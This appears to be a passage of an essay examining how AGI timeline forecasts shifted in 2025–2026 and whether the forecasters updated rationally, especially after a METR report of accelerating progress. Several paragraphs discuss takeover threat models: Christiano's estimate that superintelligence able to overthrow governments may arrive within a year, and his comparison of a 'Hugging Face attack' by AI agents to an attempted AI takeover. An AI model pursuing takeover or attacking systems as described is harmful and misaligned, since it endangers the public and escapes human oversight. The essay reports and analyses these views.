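| During 2025 | Metaculus, strong AGI | July 2031 to November 2033 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project's model, full automation of coding | 3–5 years later than in its previous model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| Summer 2026 | AI Futures Project, its main milestones | Slightly earlier |
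| November 2026 | Lifland, superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 to 2027 |

80,000 Hours attributes much of the lengthening of timelines in 2025 to disappointment with reasoning models. People had hoped that training on maths and code would also make AI good at messier tasks, such as booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. Analysts also worked out that more than two thirds of the models' improvement came from giving them longer to think, and companies didn't have the chips to keep multiplying that time. Then Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors proved able to do substantial programming projects on their own, and forecasters brought their dates forward again.

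There was real news in both directions, but 80,000 Hours judged in February 2026 that the mood had probably swung too far each time. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that the faster rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index since the arrival of reasoning models continued through both swings. Anyone who relied mainly on that index had little reason to change their forecast dates much in either direction. Someone who cared mainly about whether AI could work for hours without supervision had more reason to, because the index combines many other abilities.

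The excess-movement test does not work directly on the dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no similar limit exists for a series of expected values, because a value such as a date has no fixed scale, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Medians, which most AI forecasters publish, can also move a lot when the underlying probabilities change only a little. Suppose someone gives AGI a 45 percent chance of arriving before 2028 and thinks that otherwise it will take until the late 2030s. If she raises the 45 percent to 55, her median date moves about ten years earlier.

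The test requires the probability of one fixed event. Suppose a forecaster's probability of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 went from 35 percent to 20 in 2025, then to 25 in the spring of 2026 and to 55 in November. These invented figures would produce swings in the median like those in the table, but their squared changes add up to only about 0.12, below the limit of about 0.23. When the answer is known, the probability will move to 0 or 100 percent, bringing the total to about 0.42 or 0.32, respectively. Either total is over the limit, but not by enough to show that the forecaster was irrational.

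Some of the revisions corrected the model rather than responding to events. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project's early modelling left out the fact that improvements get harder to find, and including it added one to two years to the forecast. Kokotajlo's personal forecast changed less than the model's did. In The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, he says that his timelines, already longer than the scenario's, had become "a bit longer still", at around 2030.

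Small changes may be little more than noise. In the comments on the update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one forecaster said his views fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then rechecked his figures and found this was inaccurate. He added that his views weren't very stable on reflection. If a person's stated median can move because he thinks about it for another hour, a shift of a few months isn't evidence that anything in the world has changed.

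Forecasts with a fixed deadline are easier to judge. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave powerful AI about a 6 percent chance of arriving by early 2027. By Carlsmith's rule, its author should have seen at most a 12 percent chance that his estimate would ever rise to 50 percent.

### After the METR report

METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Many forecasters had already said what they expected, so this finding is a good test of how they respond.

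The AI Futures Project made the largest published change. According to thezvi, its members had expected trends to slow down if anything, and Kokotajlo had given the kind of acceleration that occurred about a 4 percent chance. Afterwards they all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

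This change fits the AI Futures Project's theory well. In December 2025, the project had moved its forecasts to later dates, largely because it expected less of a speed-up in AI research before coding was fully automated than it had before. METR then reported a large speed-up while coding was still not fully automated, so the same reasoning required earlier dates.

A surprising observation can also justify a large change in a forecast. Suppose Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027. If the acceleration had a 12 percent chance in that case and 2 percent otherwise, its overall chance was 4 percent, and seeing it should raise his estimate from 20 percent to 60 percent. This large change depends on the assumption that the acceleration was six times as likely if the AI researcher was coming in 2027.

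Kokotajlo went further, writing that the intelligence explosion would seemingly happen in 2027 "after all". A single doubling of pace gives little basis for telling an explosion from a speed-up that later fades. But he and Lifland both said their comparison with *AI 2027* depended on METR being right.

Christiano also became much more alarmed about the near future. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that he sees a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. He puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50 percent if companies press ahead as fast as they can. If that figure also applies to the coming year, the two estimates together imply about a 1 in 6 chance that superintelligence arrives within the year and the outcome is disastrous.

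thezvi thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016. If so, the new evidence changed his dates and left his theory of how AI becomes dangerous mostly intact. That is reasonable for someone who expects danger once AI automates AI research, since METR's report suggests that this is closer.

The forecast is harder to reconcile with Christiano's 2018 prediction that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. Output is growing far too slowly to complete a four-year doubling by late 2027. If superintelligence arrived by then and quickly transformed the economy, the prediction would fail. The later comment that appears to be his had already raised his estimate of the chance of such a fast takeoff to 40–50 percent, so his new view is closer to that estimate than to his original one.

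Christiano relies on more than METR's report. The introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) summarises his argument that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He accepts that the agents didn't come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences, so the attack is better evidence about what AI agents can do than about what they will try to do.

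His estimate for the next few months is unusual even among people who worry about AI takeover. Mother Jones reports that most of them think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away. It adds that they are a small circle, and that Christiano and Cotra are married. When several of them become alarmed after reading the same report, their reactions are not independent evidence.

Sceptics also had to respond to new evidence. According to Noahpinion's summary, Naam had given four main reasons in September to doubt that an explosion was near: AI could automate only short pieces of research, research brought diminishing returns, faster progress would need exponentially more money and computing power, and there was no sign yet of an acceleration. After METR's report, Naam accepted that Anthropic had sped up. He attributed much of the speed-up to the company catching up with its rivals,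 and cited economists who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it.

Naam therefore gave up most of one argument and kept the other three. This isn't necessarily evasive, because he had made those three before the report came out. New evidence also supported the claim about short tasks. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

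But a 33-fold gap may only delay the outcome he doubts. It is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, AI's performance on real work would reach today's benchmark estimate in about 20 months. Naam's case depends on his further finding that this performance is improving much more slowly than that. He also accepted an acceleration, but he gave no probability for an explosion before or after accepting it, so readers can't tell whether he changed his mind by the right amount.

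thezvi made only minor changes and complained that other people's large ones came too late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. Six weeks earlier, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Yet the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, according to thezvi, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In his later post, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 percent, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's new forecast.

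This is close to Carlsmith's argument, and it is fair criticism of anyone who already believed the companies, but less fair to people who doubted them. Suppose a forecaster thought the companies' claims were 60 percent likely to be true, and that a superhuman AI researcher had a 50 percent chance of arriving in 2027 if they were true and a 10 percent chance if they weren't. Her overall estimate should have been 34 percent. If METR's report convinced her that the claims were true, she was right to move to 50 percent, even though she had known her estimate was more likely to rise than fall. But if her estimate the week before was 10 percent, she had been ignoring evidence she already had.
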